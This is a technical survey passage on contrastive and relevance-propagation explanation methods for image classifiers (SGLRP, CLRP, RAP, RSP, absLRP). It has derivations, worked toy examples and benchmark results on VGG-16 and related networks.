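CLRP1, the version of contrastive LRP that penalises the rival classes, does not account for how probable each rival is. Iwana and colleagues proposed softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP), which divides the penalty among the rivals in proportion to their probabilities.

They use two toy networks to argue for softmax-gradient LRP. In the first, one hidden unit contributes strongly to two classes and another unit distinguishes them. Plain LRP gives the shared unit the most relevance, though it favours neither class. In the second, CLRP1 overcorrects. A unit with a strong link to the target also feeds both rivals, and the two penalties cancel its relevance completely, so the relevance ends up on the wrong input.

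Iwana and colleagues attribute the problem to CLRP1 weighting all rival classes equally. Under the z-plus rule, CLRP1 cancels a unit when its share of the target's relevance equals its average share across the rivals, no matter how improbable those rivals are. In the three-class example, grass received negative relevance in the zebra's map because the improbable sofa class had the same weight as the other rival.

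Weighting by probability changes which rivals can cancel a unit's relevance, but it does not prevent cancellation. A unit that the target shares with a probable rival still loses its relevance, and the toy network with the shared unit implies that it should.

### The gradient of the softmax

SGLRP differs from CLRP1 only in its starting relevance. It assigns each output neuron the derivative of the target class's probability with respect to that neuron's logit. Both methods use the same propagation rules and set negative pixel relevances to zero at the end.

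The target's probability is $p_t = e^{z_t}/S$, where $S = \sum_j e^{z_j}$ runs over all classes. Raising the logit of a rival $n$ changes only the denominator, so

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_n} = -\frac{e^{z_t} e^{z_n}}{S^2} = -p_t\,p_n.$$

Raising the target's own logit changes the denominator in the same way, which contributes $-p_t^2$, and also changes the numerator, which contributes $p_t$. The starting relevance is therefore

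$$R_n = \begin{cases} p_t(1 - p_t) & \text{if } n = t, \\ -p_t\,p_n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rivals' probabilities add up to $1 - p_t$, so their penalties add up to $-p_t(1-p_t)$ and the whole vector sums to zero. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, explain that this happens because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The addition multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so $p_t$ stays the same and its derivatives with respect to the logits must sum to zero. CLRP1's starting relevance also sums to zero, but only because Gu and colleagues chose the penalty to match the target's score.

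### A weighted average of the rivals' maps

Z-plus propagation is linear in the starting relevance, so one can compute the map of each class separately and combine the maps afterwards. Let $M_n$ be the pixel map that results from placing one unit of relevance on class $n$ alone. Before clipping, the SGLRP map is

$$p_t(1-p_t)\,M_t - \sum_{n \ne t} p_t\,p_n\,M_n \;=\; p_t(1-p_t)\left( M_t - \sum_{n \neq t} \frac{p_n}{1-p_t}\, M_n \right).$$

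The factor in front affects only the brightness. Inside the bracket is the target's map minus an average of the rivals' maps, with weights $p_n/(1-p_t)$ that sum to 1. The same step for CLRP1 gives

$$z_t\left( M_t - \sum_{n \ne t} \frac{1}{N-1}\, M_n \right).$$

SGLRP and CLRP1 differ only in overall scale and in how they weight the rival classes. SGLRP weights each rival by its probability divided by the total probability of all the rivals. If the rivals are equally probable, the two methods' heatmaps differ only in scale.

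In the three-class example, the zebra and the elephant each have a probability of 0.495 and the sofa has 0.009. The starting relevance for "zebra" is 0.2500 on the zebra, −0.2455 on the elephant and −0.0045 on the sofa. The following comparison uses the network with one mixing layer. Its weights are the elephant and sofa penalties divided by 0.25.

| Method | Weight of elephant | Weight of sofa | Zebra map before clipping |
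|---|---|---|---|
| CLRP1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.100, −0.050, −0.050 |
| SGLRP | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.100, −0.098, −0.002 |

SGLRP moves nearly all of the penalty to the second pixel, which contains the evidence for the elephant, and leaves the grass pixel almost neutral. Clipping then removes both negative values, leaving only the first pixel under either method. For the sofa, the two methods agree even before clipping because the sofa's rivals are equally probable.

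CLRP1 and SGLRP differ visibly only when the target shares a feature with a probable rival but not with the improbable ones. Suppose the sofa's logit of 2 came from a fourth unit that responds to cushions, and grass did not count towards the sofa. For the zebra, CLRP1 would then give 0.5 to the stripes unit and 0.25 to the grass unit. SGLRP would give them 0.5 and 0.009, because grass counts as much towards the elephant as towards the zebra. If hundreds of absent classes replaced the sofa, CLRP1 would leave the grass almost as bright as the stripes, while SGLRP would still remove it as long as those classes had little total probability.

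The same arithmetic applies to the water ouzel, whose CLRP1 map keeps the features that all birds share. If the network assigns most of the remaining probability to other birds, SGLRP subtracts mainly bird maps. Iwana and colleagues report that SGLRP tends to do better than CLRP when the dataset contains many classes similar to the target, but they support this only with example maps, without a separate measurement.

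### Nearly certain predictions

As $p_t$ approaches 1, the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ approaches zero and the starting relevance shrinks with it. The weights do not shrink. Cancelling the common denominator $S$ gives

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_t} = \frac{e^{z_n}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}},$$

which is a softmax over the rivals alone, with no trace of the target's logit. If a bias added 10 to the zebra's logit in the three-class example, the zebra's probability would rise to 99.995 per cent and its starting relevance would fall from 0.25 to 0.000046. The elephant would keep its weight of 0.982. After normalisation the heatmap would look exactly as it did before.

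The shrinking can still cause numerical problems. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same weighted difference for Grad-CAM, a method that adds up a layer's feature maps, each weighted by its average gradient. In one example, the network ResNet-18 classifies a photograph as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The Grad-CAM map of the logit highlights the animal, but the map of the probability does not. Rounding could cause a similar failure in SGLRP. In single precision, a probability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 rounds to 1, so the target's starting relevance becomes exactly zero while tiny penalties remain on the rivals. The map then has no positive pixels, and clipping leaves it blank. Computing the weights directly from the rivals' logits and dropping the factor in front would avoid this.

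Cai's own remedy is to explain the sum $z_t + \ln p_t$. The resulting map is

$$M_t + (1-p_t)\left( M_t - \sum_{n \neq t} \frac{p_n}{1-p_t}\, M_n \right),$$

so as the prediction becomes certain, the contrast fades and the ordinary map of the logit takes over. This suits Grad-CAM, whose ordinary map found the axolotl. Under the z-plus rule the ordinary map is the one that hardly depends on the class, so the same remedy would bring the original fault back for the most confident predictions.

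Explaining the logarithm of the probability doesn't solve the problem by itself either. It divides the starting relevance by $p_t$, which keeps the relevance from vanishing when the target is improbable but leaves the factor $1-p_t$ in place. Lerma and Lucas tried it with Grad-CAM and barely saw a difference, as expected from a change of scale.

### Tests on VGG-16

Iwana and colleagues compared SGLRP with plain LRP, CLRP, Guided Grad-CAM and a random baseline on VGG-16, using 50,000 ImageNet images. For the masking test, they repeated Gu and colleagues' patch ablation with patches 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide and recorded the change in the target class's probability.

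With the true class as the target, SGLRP lowered the probability more than plain LRP or CLRP at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM lowered it slightly more than SGLRP for patches of 5 pixels and up. Iwana and colleagues recognised that a method might do well on this test merely by finding the most conspicuous object, because that object usually belongs to the true class. VGG-16 ranks the true class first for 69.63 per cent of the images, so they repeated the test with the second most probable class.

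SGLRP performed best at every patch size in the repeat. Masking a random point and masking the peak of the plain LRP map both raised the target's probability. The repeat is the paper's most useful experiment because a map that only finds the main object fails it.

In the pointing game, Iwana and colleagues kept a growing share of each map's positive pixels, starting with the strongest, and scored how many lay inside the box around the target. They call this share the energy, although it is based on the number of pixels, whereas Gu and colleagues added up the pixels' values. SGLRP scored highest among the LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM scored higher than SGLRP at energies below 67 per cent, and lower from that point on. Its strongest pixels were therefore more reliably on the target, but SGLRP left fewer weak positive pixels outside the box.

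The exact scores should be read with some caution. Iwana and colleagues define accuracy as hits divided by hits plus misses, counted over pixels. A random map should then score roughly the fraction of the image that the box covers, yet their random baseline scored close to zero at every energy level. They may have counted hits per image, as Gu and colleagues did, in which case a single pixel outside the box would make the whole map a miss.

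The example maps are consistent with the masking results. SGLRP removed almost the entire spider from the map for "spider web", a person and some buildings from the map for "submarine", and guitars and a chair from the map for "banjo". In the zebra and elephant photographs that Gu and colleagues had used, Iwana and colleagues found that SGLRP gave sharper outlines and less background noise than CLRP.

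### Where the maps fail

SGLRP did poorly when the target filled the whole image. Iwana and colleagues give no separate reason for this, but a likely one is that the starting relevance sums to zero. As with CLRP, the pixel values then also sum to zero before clipping, so a map with positive values in some places must have negative values in others. When the object fills the image, some of those negative values fall on the object, and clipping removes that part of it from the map.

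SGLRP also had trouble with targets that play a minor role in the picture. For "chocolate sauce", Iwana and colleagues say that other classes overwhelm the target. The target and its rivals start with equal total relevance, so the rivals can't overwhelm it by amount alone. It seems more likely that the z-plus map for the sauce mostly shows the main object, so subtracting the main object's own map leaves little behind. CLRP had the same difficulty with such images.

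On ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, the SGLRP maps for "zebra" resembled those for VGG-16. On InceptionV3, the maps from SGLRP, plain LRP and CLRP were all very sparse. Iwana and colleagues suspect that the network's complicated structure is the cause. The softmax gradient is unlikely to be the cause, since plain LRP doesn't use it.

### The same weights in gradient methods

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) derives the same weights from a more general argument. People who ask why a classifier chose one class usually want to know why it did not choose another, and an explanation of a single logit can't show that. In a linear classifier, a feature's contribution to a class's logit is its value times its weight for that class. Adding the same amount to the feature's weight for every class changes its contribution to each logit, but it shifts all the logits equally and so leaves the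 probabilities unchanged. Explanations of a logit can therefore differ between two classifiers that always output the same probabilities.

Subtracting an average over the rivals removes this ambiguity, and Wang and Wang compare three ways of averaging. Their mean contrast weights all rivals equally, as CLRP1 does, and their max contrast uses only the strongest rival. They recommend a weighted contrast, which weights the rivals by a softmax over their logits, as SGLRP does. They show that for gradients, gradient times input and Grad-CAM, the weighted contrast equals back-propagating from the target's probability, up to scale, so it takes a single backward pass. They also prove that for any linear propagation rule, one can form the contrast at any layer and propagate the result down from there.

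This last result applies to the z-plus rule, so SGLRP is the weighted contrast of z-plus maps. Wang and Wang nevertheless call its use of the softmax gradient "insufficiently justified", because the gradient serves only as the initial relevance and other rules propagate it through the lower layers. They don't elaborate, but a small change to the three-class example gives their objection some support.

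Suppose the weight of the trunk unit increases by 1 for all three classes. The logits become 8, 8 and 4, and the probabilities stay the same, as they would for any image. For the elephant, 0.6 of the z-plus relevance now goes to the trunk and 0.4 to grass, while the zebra's is still split equally between stripes and grass. SGLRP's value for grass in the zebra's explanation therefore rises from −0.009 to 0.098, and grass now appears in the clipped map at about a fifth of the strength of stripes. Gradient times input, started from the same softmax gradient, gives the same values before and after the change.

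*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the ambiguity on a real network. It alters a classifier by adding the same term to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The term depends strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps of the logits, intended to locate a football, become strongly distorted, while maps of the probabilities do not change. The paper extends the warning to LRP. The trunk example suggests that starting from the softmax gradient protects z-plus only partially, because the rule divides each class's relevance according to that class's own positive contributions.

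Wang and Wang tested their weighted contrast with gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies activations by gradients. None of these is z-plus LRP, so the results are evidence about the weighting more than about SGLRP itself. In one experiment, they changed every pixel slightly in the direction that the explanation marked as favourable, using nine networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most. Following the gradient of the logit raised the logit without a matching rise in accuracy.

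In another experiment they fine-tuned VGG-16 on five datasets of closely related classes, such as bird species and car models. They used only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. In each image they kept only the pixels with positive values in a map, or only those with negative values, and blurred or masked the rest. They then measured how the top two classes split their combined probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiment on the bird images in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). The results below are for Grad-CAM with blurring.

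| Study and class explained | Share before blurring | Positive pixels kept: logit map | Positive pixels kept: weighted contrast | Negative pixels kept: logit map | Negative pixels kept: weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang, top class | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Wang and Wang, second class | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
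| Eriksson and colleagues, second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The effect is largest for the second class. Keeping the pixels that the weighted contrast marks as positive for this class usually makes it the model's top prediction, while keeping those that the logit map marks as positive does not.

The mean contrast barely changed the Grad-CAM maps. With 200 bird species, the positive and negative values in the rivals' maps largely cancelled, leaving little to subtract. CLRP1 uses the same equal weights but has a strong effect, because z-plus maps contain no negative values and their average keeps the foreground relevance that the classes share. The max contrast turned the maps of the two leading classes into exact negatives of each other and lost any feature that mattered to the third.

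Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numbers, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, which they suspect is because the heatmaps were drawn differently. They also found that the published formula for the pixel changes was wrong, and learned from Wang and Wang that the actual limit on those changes was three times the stated one. In their reproduction, the max contrast also raised probability and accuracy. On vision transformers, which process an image as patches that can all influence one another, Grad-CAM gave mostly meaningless maps with or without the contrast. A method that follows the attention between patches worked better, and the contrast sharpened its maps when the leading classes had similar probabilities.

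Eriksson and colleagues' main reservation is that all of Wang and Wang's results are scored by the target's probability. They consider it obvious that a method that starts from that probability will beat the same method started from the logit. The same objection applies to the masking tests of SGLRP, which also record the target's probability, but not to the pointing game, where the score depends on a box that a person drew.

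Eriksson and colleagues also tested the images that Wang and Wang had left out, those whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The top class had an average probability of 0.985 on these images. When they kept only its positive pixels and blurred the rest, the average was 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. They explain that the subtraction changes little because the maps of many improbable rivals cancel one another and the dominant class has a larger gradient than the rest. Neither reason applies to SGLRP, because its rival maps have no negative values to cancel and each has the same total as the target's map per unit of relevance. SGLRP subtracts in full however small the rivals' probabilities are. If a network assigns 99.9 per cent to "zebra" and 0.09 per cent to "horse", the horse still makes up nine tenths of what SGLRP subtracts.

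## Relative attributing propagation: ranking neurons by how much they influence the output

Contrastive LRP and SGLRP change the starting relevance but keep the usual propagation rules. Relative attributing propagation (RAP) starts from the logit of one class, without subtracting a rival class, and changes how relevance passes between layers. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, designed it to correct a different fault, in which positive and negative relevance are assigned to the same object and cancel out. A RAP map contrasts neurons that influence the output strongly with neurons that hardly influence it, rather than contrasting the zebra with the elephant.

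### Cancellation on the object

The fault appears under alpha-beta rules that keep some negative relevance, such as alpha 2, beta 1. If a neuron supplies half of the positive input of one upper neuron and all of the negative input of another, and each upper neuron has a relevance of 1, the lower neuron receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the first and −1 from the second, for a total of zero. A neuron with a high activation is especially likely to receive large amounts of both positive and negative relevance, because its activation enlarges every contribution it makes.

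Nam and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a dog. They propagated relevance only along positive contributions, then only along negative ones, and both maps highlighted the dog. When they combined the two with alpha 2, beta 1, most of the relevance cancelled, leaving positive and negative spots scattered close together wherever one sign exceeded the other. They say the epsilon rule, integrated gradients and pattern attribution (a method that estimates which part of a neuron's input carries signal) have similar problems.

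Whether cancellation is a fault depends on what relevance should measure. If a neuron raises the class score through one upper neuron and lowers it by the same amount through another, removing its contributions leaves the score unchanged, so zero is a reasonable value for its net effect. Nam and colleagues want relevance to measure how large a part the neuron plays in producing the next layer's activations, and by that standard zero is wrong. They propose ranking neurons by the size of their influence, regardless of its direction, and giving negative relevance only to neurons with little influence.

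### From the logit to the penultimate layer

RAP has three steps, and the first, absolute influence normalisation, happens only once, between the output and the penultimate layer. The algorithm takes the contribution of each penultimate neuron $i$ to the logit $z_t$ of the chosen class and enlarges it slightly to account for the bias $b_t$:

$$c_i = a_i w_{it}\,\frac{z_t + b_t}{z_t}.$$

The contributions alone sum to $z_t - b_t$. After the correction they sum to $z_t - b_t^2/z_t$, which is very close to the logit if the bias is small. RAP then replaces each value with its absolute size and rescales the result to keep the total:

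$$R_i = |c_i| \, \frac{\sum_{i'} c_{i'}}{\sum_{i'} |c_{i'}|}.$$

In the three-class example, the contributions to the zebra score are 4 from stripes, −2 from the trunk and 4 from grass. They sum to 6 and their absolute values sum to 10, so RAP multiplies the absolute values by 0.6 and assigns 2.4, 1.2 and 2.4. The trunk gets positive relevance for "zebra" even though it lowered the zebra score.

Bach and colleagues used this division as their counterexample to relying on conservation alone, and Nam and colleagues adopt it on purpose. A positive value in a RAP map therefore means roughly "this mattered", whereas under the plain signed rule it means "evidence for this class".

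### Propagation and the uniform shift

From the penultimate layer down, RAP repeats two steps in every layer. Write $c_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $c_{ij}^+$ and $c_{ij}^-$ for its positive and negative parts. The relevance $R_j$ first goes to the neurons with positive contributions, exactly as under the z-plus rule. RAP then gives an additional amount $\nu_j$ to the neurons with negative contributions:

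$$\nu_j = R_j\,\frac{\sum_i |c_{ij}^-|}{\sum_i |c_{ij}|}, \qquad \bar R_i = \sum_j \left( \frac{c_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} c_{i'j}^+}\,R_j + \frac{c_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} c_{i'j}^-}\,\nu_j \right).$$

The fraction in $\nu_j$ is the share of the neuron's total input, measured in absolute size, that is negative. Nam and colleagues use absolute sizes because dividing by the net input would bring back the plain signed rule's unstable denominator. Both fractions in the second formula are positive, so a neuron that inhibits a relevant neuron gains relevance from it.

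The layer now holds too much relevance, because each upper neuron has handed down $R_j + \nu_j$. The uniform shift removes the excess by taking the same amount from every active neuron. If $\Gamma$ neurons in the layer have non-zero activation, then

$$R_i = \bar R_i - \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_j \nu_j$$

for each of them, and inactive neurons stay at zero. The total is once again what it was in the layer above. Neurons that had received less than the shift become negative.

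The shift needs a new example, because the mixing layers in the three-class example have no negative weights and so produce no excess. In the new example, one upper neuron has a relevance of 10, and the four active neurons below it have contributions of 6, 2, −2 and 0.

| Contribution | Along positive contributions | Along negative contributions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 0 | 7 |
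| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The excess is 2, and the shift subtracts 0.5 from each neuron. The inhibiting neuron ends up with 1.5, nearly as much as the neuron that excites with equal strength, while the neuron that does nothing ends up negative. The inhibiting neuron gets slightly less because the formula divides its contribution by the sum of all the absolute contributions, but divides an exciting neuron's contribution by the sum of only the positive ones.

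Negative relevance still means low priority in lower layers. An upper neuron with negative relevance passes it to every lower neuron that contributed to it, whether positively or negatively. At the pixels, RAP switches to the bounded-input rule, as most LRP variants do. Nam and colleagues found that the positive and negative regions in VGG-16 formed gradually from layer to layer.

### What happens to the class

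Everything below the penultimate layer is linear in the relevance and identical for all classes. Let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ hold the shares along positive and negative contributions, let $d$ list the negative fraction of each upper neuron's input, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with $d$ on its diagonal, and let $u$ have a 1 for every active lower neuron and a 0 for the rest. One layer of RAP then multiplies the relevance by

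$$Z^+ + Z^- D - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,u\,d^T.$$

This matrix depends on the image and the trained weights, but not on the class being explained. The class affects the result only through the starting values on the penultimate layer, and taking absolute values has already made those more alike. The results for the three-class example with one mixing layer, per unit of starting relevance, are as follows.

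| Class | On the units: z-plus | On the units: RAP | Pixel map: z-plus | Pixel map: RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 |
| Elephant | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.38, 0.28 |
| Sofa | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |

The difference between the two animals at the first pixel is 0.10 under z-plus but only 0.04 under RAP. Z-plus leaves the trunk out of the zebra's explanation, which keeps that explanation different from the elephant's. RAP includes the trunk, but with the wrong sign for telling the animals apart.

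Stronger opposing evidence makes this worse. Suppose the stripes counted −2 against the elephant instead of −1, and the trunk did the same against the zebra. The contributions would be 4, −4 and 4 for the zebra and −4, 4 and 4 for the elephant. RAP would give each unit a third of the relevance for both animals, so their maps would be identical before propagation began. Z-plus would still give the units different relevance for each animal.

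The shift doesn't fix this. It introduces negative entries, so the rank-collapse theorem of Sixt and colleagues does not cover RAP as it stands. But the shift subtracts the same amount from every active neuron, and the same neurons are active for every class. If two classes produce the same excess in a layer, the shift lowers both maps equally and the difference between them stays the same. Each map then shows a sharper boundary between object and background, which a reader could easily mistake for better discrimination between classes.

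### Tests of RAP

Nam and colleagues tested RAP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, explaining the class that the network predicted. Their first measure, the outside-inside ratio, compares the average relevance outside the box around the object with the average inside it. They extended it to negative relevance:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean positive outside} + \text{mean negative inside}}{\text{mean positive inside} + \text{mean negative outside}},$$

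where the negative values count by their size. Lower is better. With negative relevance included, RAP scored 0.252 on VGG-16 and 0.164 on ResNet-50, while alpha 2, beta 1 scored 0.616 and 0.302. Gradient times input scored close to 1 on both networks, which is what a map that ignores the box would get.

The second measure turns each map into a segmentation of the object and compares it with a hand-drawn mask, using 4,276 images from ImageNet and 1,449 from Pascal VOC 2012. The score, mean intersection over union (mIOU), divides the area the two masks share by the area that either covers, and averages the result. The segmentation scores below are percentages for VGG-16, and the ratios use positive relevance only.

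| Method | Outside-inside, VGG-16 | Outside-inside, ResNet-50 | mIOU, ImageNet | mIOU, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.341 | 0.166 | 62.23 | 55.60 |
| Z-plus | 0.474 | 0.429 | 55.78 | 49.82 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.524 | 0.299 | 50.86 | 46.85 |
| Pattern attribution | 0.415 | – | 58.05 | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.427 | 0.296 | 49.87 | 43.63 |

RAP leads in every column. Nam and colleagues cut maps with both signs at zero and maps with only positive values at their mean. This difference probably doesn't explain RAP's lead. Cutting a z-plus map at its mean has much the same effect as applying one uniform shift at the pixels, whereas RAP applies the shift in every layer. Nam and colleagues also report stable results with percentiles and the median as cut-offs.

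On ImageNet, RAP also came close to systems built to find objects. DeepMask reached 58.69, DeepSaliency 62.12 and the best of them 64.22, but all were trained on bounding boxes or similar annotations, which RAP doesn't need. RAP's score seems to depend on the implementation. In a later paper, three of RAP's five authors report 59.46 on the same benchmark with a PyTorch network, whereas the original comparison used Keras.

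In a third test, Nam and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, setting 100 at a time to zero, up to 4,000, or about 8 per cent of an image at VGG-16's usual resolution. The network's accuracy hardly fell when they used RAP to rank the pixels, but it dropped quickly with the other methods that assign negative relevance. This is good evidence that RAP's negative regions are unimportant to the prediction. It also shows how RAP's negative values differ from those of a signed rule, where deleting the most negative pixels removes evidence against the class and might disturb the network more.

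The perturbation test used 10,000 images that the network had classified correctly, so here too a method could do well just by finding the main object. Nam and colleagues describe their maps as "indicative of objectness" and able to separate the main object from the rest of the image, and they list this as one of the properties they wanted.

### Relative sectional propagation

Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, credit RAP with finding objects well but write that it "is not distinguishable among the predicted classes". They explain that highly active neurons take the largest share of relevance whatever the target, which they call "winner always wins". They also argue that contrastive excitation backpropagation can leave positive or negative values on the background or on a watermark, because it shows only where one class has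 more relevance than the others.

Their replacement, relative sectional propagation (RSP), takes rival classes into account again. They call a class hostile if its evidence interferes with finding evidence for the target class. For example, if a network recognises a bottle and a person in one photograph and the bottle is the target, the person is hostile. The networks in their main experiments assign several labels to an image, so the hostile classes are normally the other classes the network predicted.

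RSP makes its comparison at the last convolutional layer. Let $x_{uk}$ be the activation at position $u$ in channel $k$, and let $\bar g_k^{\,t}$ be the gradient of the target's score with respect to that channel, averaged over positions. For each class RSP computes

$$G_{uk}^{t} = \lambda \max(0,\; x_{uk}\,\bar g_k^{\,t}),$$

where $\lambda$ scales the largest value to 1. This is Grad-CAM without the final sum over channels. With $n$ hostile classes $h$, the relative gradient map is

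$$F_{uk} = n\,G_{uk}^{t} - \sum_{h} G_{uk}^{h}.$$

Multiplying by $n$ gives the target as much weight as all the competing classes together. This balance is cruder than CLRP's because it equalises the maxima instead of the totals. Gu and colleagues had rejected this kind of scaling. The formula gives zero everywhere if the network predicts only one class. A second version handles that case by treating all the other classes as hostile and computing $F$ with contrastive excitation backpropagation.

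Next, RSP purges conflicting values. At each position, it sums $F$ over the channels and sets to zero every value whose sign differs from that of the sum. If the channels at one position hold −5, −2 and 3, the sum is −4, so the 3 is set to zero and a total of −7 remains. Nam and colleagues illustrate the need for purging with ResNet-50 and an image of a person and a dog. With "person" as the target, the dog's region had a negative sum but still contained many positive channels. Without purging, these positive values grew as they were propagated to lower layers and cancelled the negative ones, and the corners of the image turned negative instead of the dog. Purging makes the heatmap cleaner by discarding conflicting evidence at each position, so a position where both classes have real support is assigned to only one of them.

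RSP then rescales the map so that the positive values sum to twice the total size of the negative ones. Otherwise, the two totals could cancel out and leave no relevance to conserve.

RSP propagates the positive and negative sections separately. For each section, it replaces the trained weights with new ones, computed by differentiating that section of the layer's output with respect to the weights and multiplying by the relevance there. In a convolution, the derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the input that the weight multiplies, so the new weight between two channels is the sum, over all positions, of input activation times output relevance. RSP then divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to activation times new weight, which preserves each section's total relevance.

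In these formulas as printed, the trained weight drops out of the step. Relevance flows to input channels that are active in the same places as the relevant output channels, whether the inputs excite or inhibit those outputs. The trained weights still matter indirectly, through the activations and the starting map. When Nam and colleagues replaced the weights of VGG-16 with random ones, layer by layer from the top, the maps changed drastically.

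A uniform shift completes each layer. If the relevance after propagation is $\hat R_i$ and sums to $S$, every active neuron receives

$$R_i = 2\hat R_i - \frac{S}{\Gamma},$$

so the total is $2S - S = S$. RSP purges the result, carries on to the next layer and ends with the bounded-input rule. As in RAP, the shift makes weakly relevant neurons negative. Negative relevance therefore has two possible sources in an RSP map, and a blue region can be a rival object or plain background.

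RSP separates classes where RAP doesn't, and the RSP paper reports better localisation than most methods that propagate down to the first layer. The separation comes from subtracting Grad-CAM maps, or contrastive excitation maps, at the last convolution, while RAP's idea of influence contributes the sharp objects and negative background. The best choice of hostile classes depends on the network. Using only the predicted classes worked better on VGG-16, while treating all other classes as hostile worked better on ResNet-50, which sometimes assigned two classes to one object, producing overlapping maps.

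### Absolute-magnitude LRP and the unrelated Relative LRP

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, keep RAP's focus on magnitudes but drop the shift. They call the even subtraction arbitrary and say it lacks a justification. This is slightly harsh, since Nam and colleagues do argue that feature maps differ in which neurons are active, and that subtracting evenly avoids losing the important parts of any one map. Their reason is weak, though, and other ways of removing the excess would conserve relevance just as well.

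The other criticism is that RAP uses z-plus's rule of dividing by positive contributions only, which hides how strong the contributions are. Vukadin and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs of 1 and two hidden neurons that feed the output with weight 1. The first hidden neuron receives 2 and −1 from the two inputs, and the second receives −5 and 6, so both have an activation of 1. Z-plus gives the two inputs equal relevance, although the second input's positive contribution is 6 and the first's is only 2.

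Their rule, absLRP, divides by the size of the neuron's net input:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\left|\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}\right| + \epsilon}\,R_j.$$

This assigns relevance to the inputs in the ratio 2 to 6, or 0.25 and 0.75 after normalisation. The plain signed rule gives −3 and 5, because the first input on balance lowers the output. If the inputs were ordinary hidden neurons, RAP would give them 1.06 and 0.94, ranking the one that lowers the output slightly ahead. AbsLRP ranks them in the right order but still assigns positive relevance to the first input.

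A drawback of absLRP is that it does not conserve relevance. For example, a hidden neuron with contributions of −5 and 6 passes down six times the relevance it received. Like the plain signed rule, absLRP also has a small denominator when the contributions nearly cancel.

To make the maps depend on the class, Vukadin and colleagues borrow the starting relevance of contrastive LRP, with 1 on the target and $-1/N$ on each of the other classes, where $N$ counts all classes. Without conservation, the maps for the target and the other classes may have unequal totals. The combined method did well on their own score, which multiplies how faithfully and stably a map follows the network by how well it singles out one image in a mosaic of four. On ImageNet with VGG-16, it scored 0.272, compared with 0.12 for contrastive LRP. On ResNet-50, the scores were 0.272 and 0.283, a difference that was not statistically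 significant. Since both methods subtract the other classes in nearly the same way, the new rule seems to help on VGG-16 and make no difference on ResNet-50.

Relative LRP (R-LRP) is unrelated to RAP despite the similar name. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) aimed to avoid dividing by small sums without adding a constant that needs tuning. They multiply each contribution by the relevance above and divide by the neuron's number of inputs, which is never close to zero. According to them, this conserves relevance up to a common factor. R-LRP keeps the signs of contributions, applies no uniform shift and subtracts no rival class.

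## The epsilon rule in the upper layers: keeping evidence against a class

LRP's developers attribute the lack of class discrimination to using one rule for the whole network. They recommend combining a signed rule close to the gradient in the upper layers, where many classes share few neurons, with a positive-weighted rule further down, where gradients are noisy. Propagation still starts from the logit of a single class, and the method does not subtract a competing class.

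Lapuschkin and three co-authors used such a composite in 2017 to compare networks that classify age and gender, and later papers adopted the pattern. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note that the composite became standard because people liked how the heatmaps looked, and they set out to measure whether it was any better.

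### Why one rule does not suit every layer

The penultimate layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons shared by 1,000 classes. A neuron there can count towards some classes and against others, as the trunk unit does in the three-class example. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) restate the developers' reasoning that the plain signed rule suits the upper layers because these layers represent overlapping class concepts and the rule follows the activations and the gradient. Z-plus would discard the negative connections in these layers.

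Positive-only rules also go wrong at the output when a logit is negative, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn. Suppose the trunk's weight for the zebra were −5, so that stripes, trunk and grass contributed 4, −10 and 4 and the logit was −2. Z-plus would split the −2 equally between stripes and grass and give the trunk 0. The evidence for the zebra would then appear as evidence against it, and the trunk's real counterevidence would be lost. The signed rule keeps the original contributions of 4, −10 and 4.

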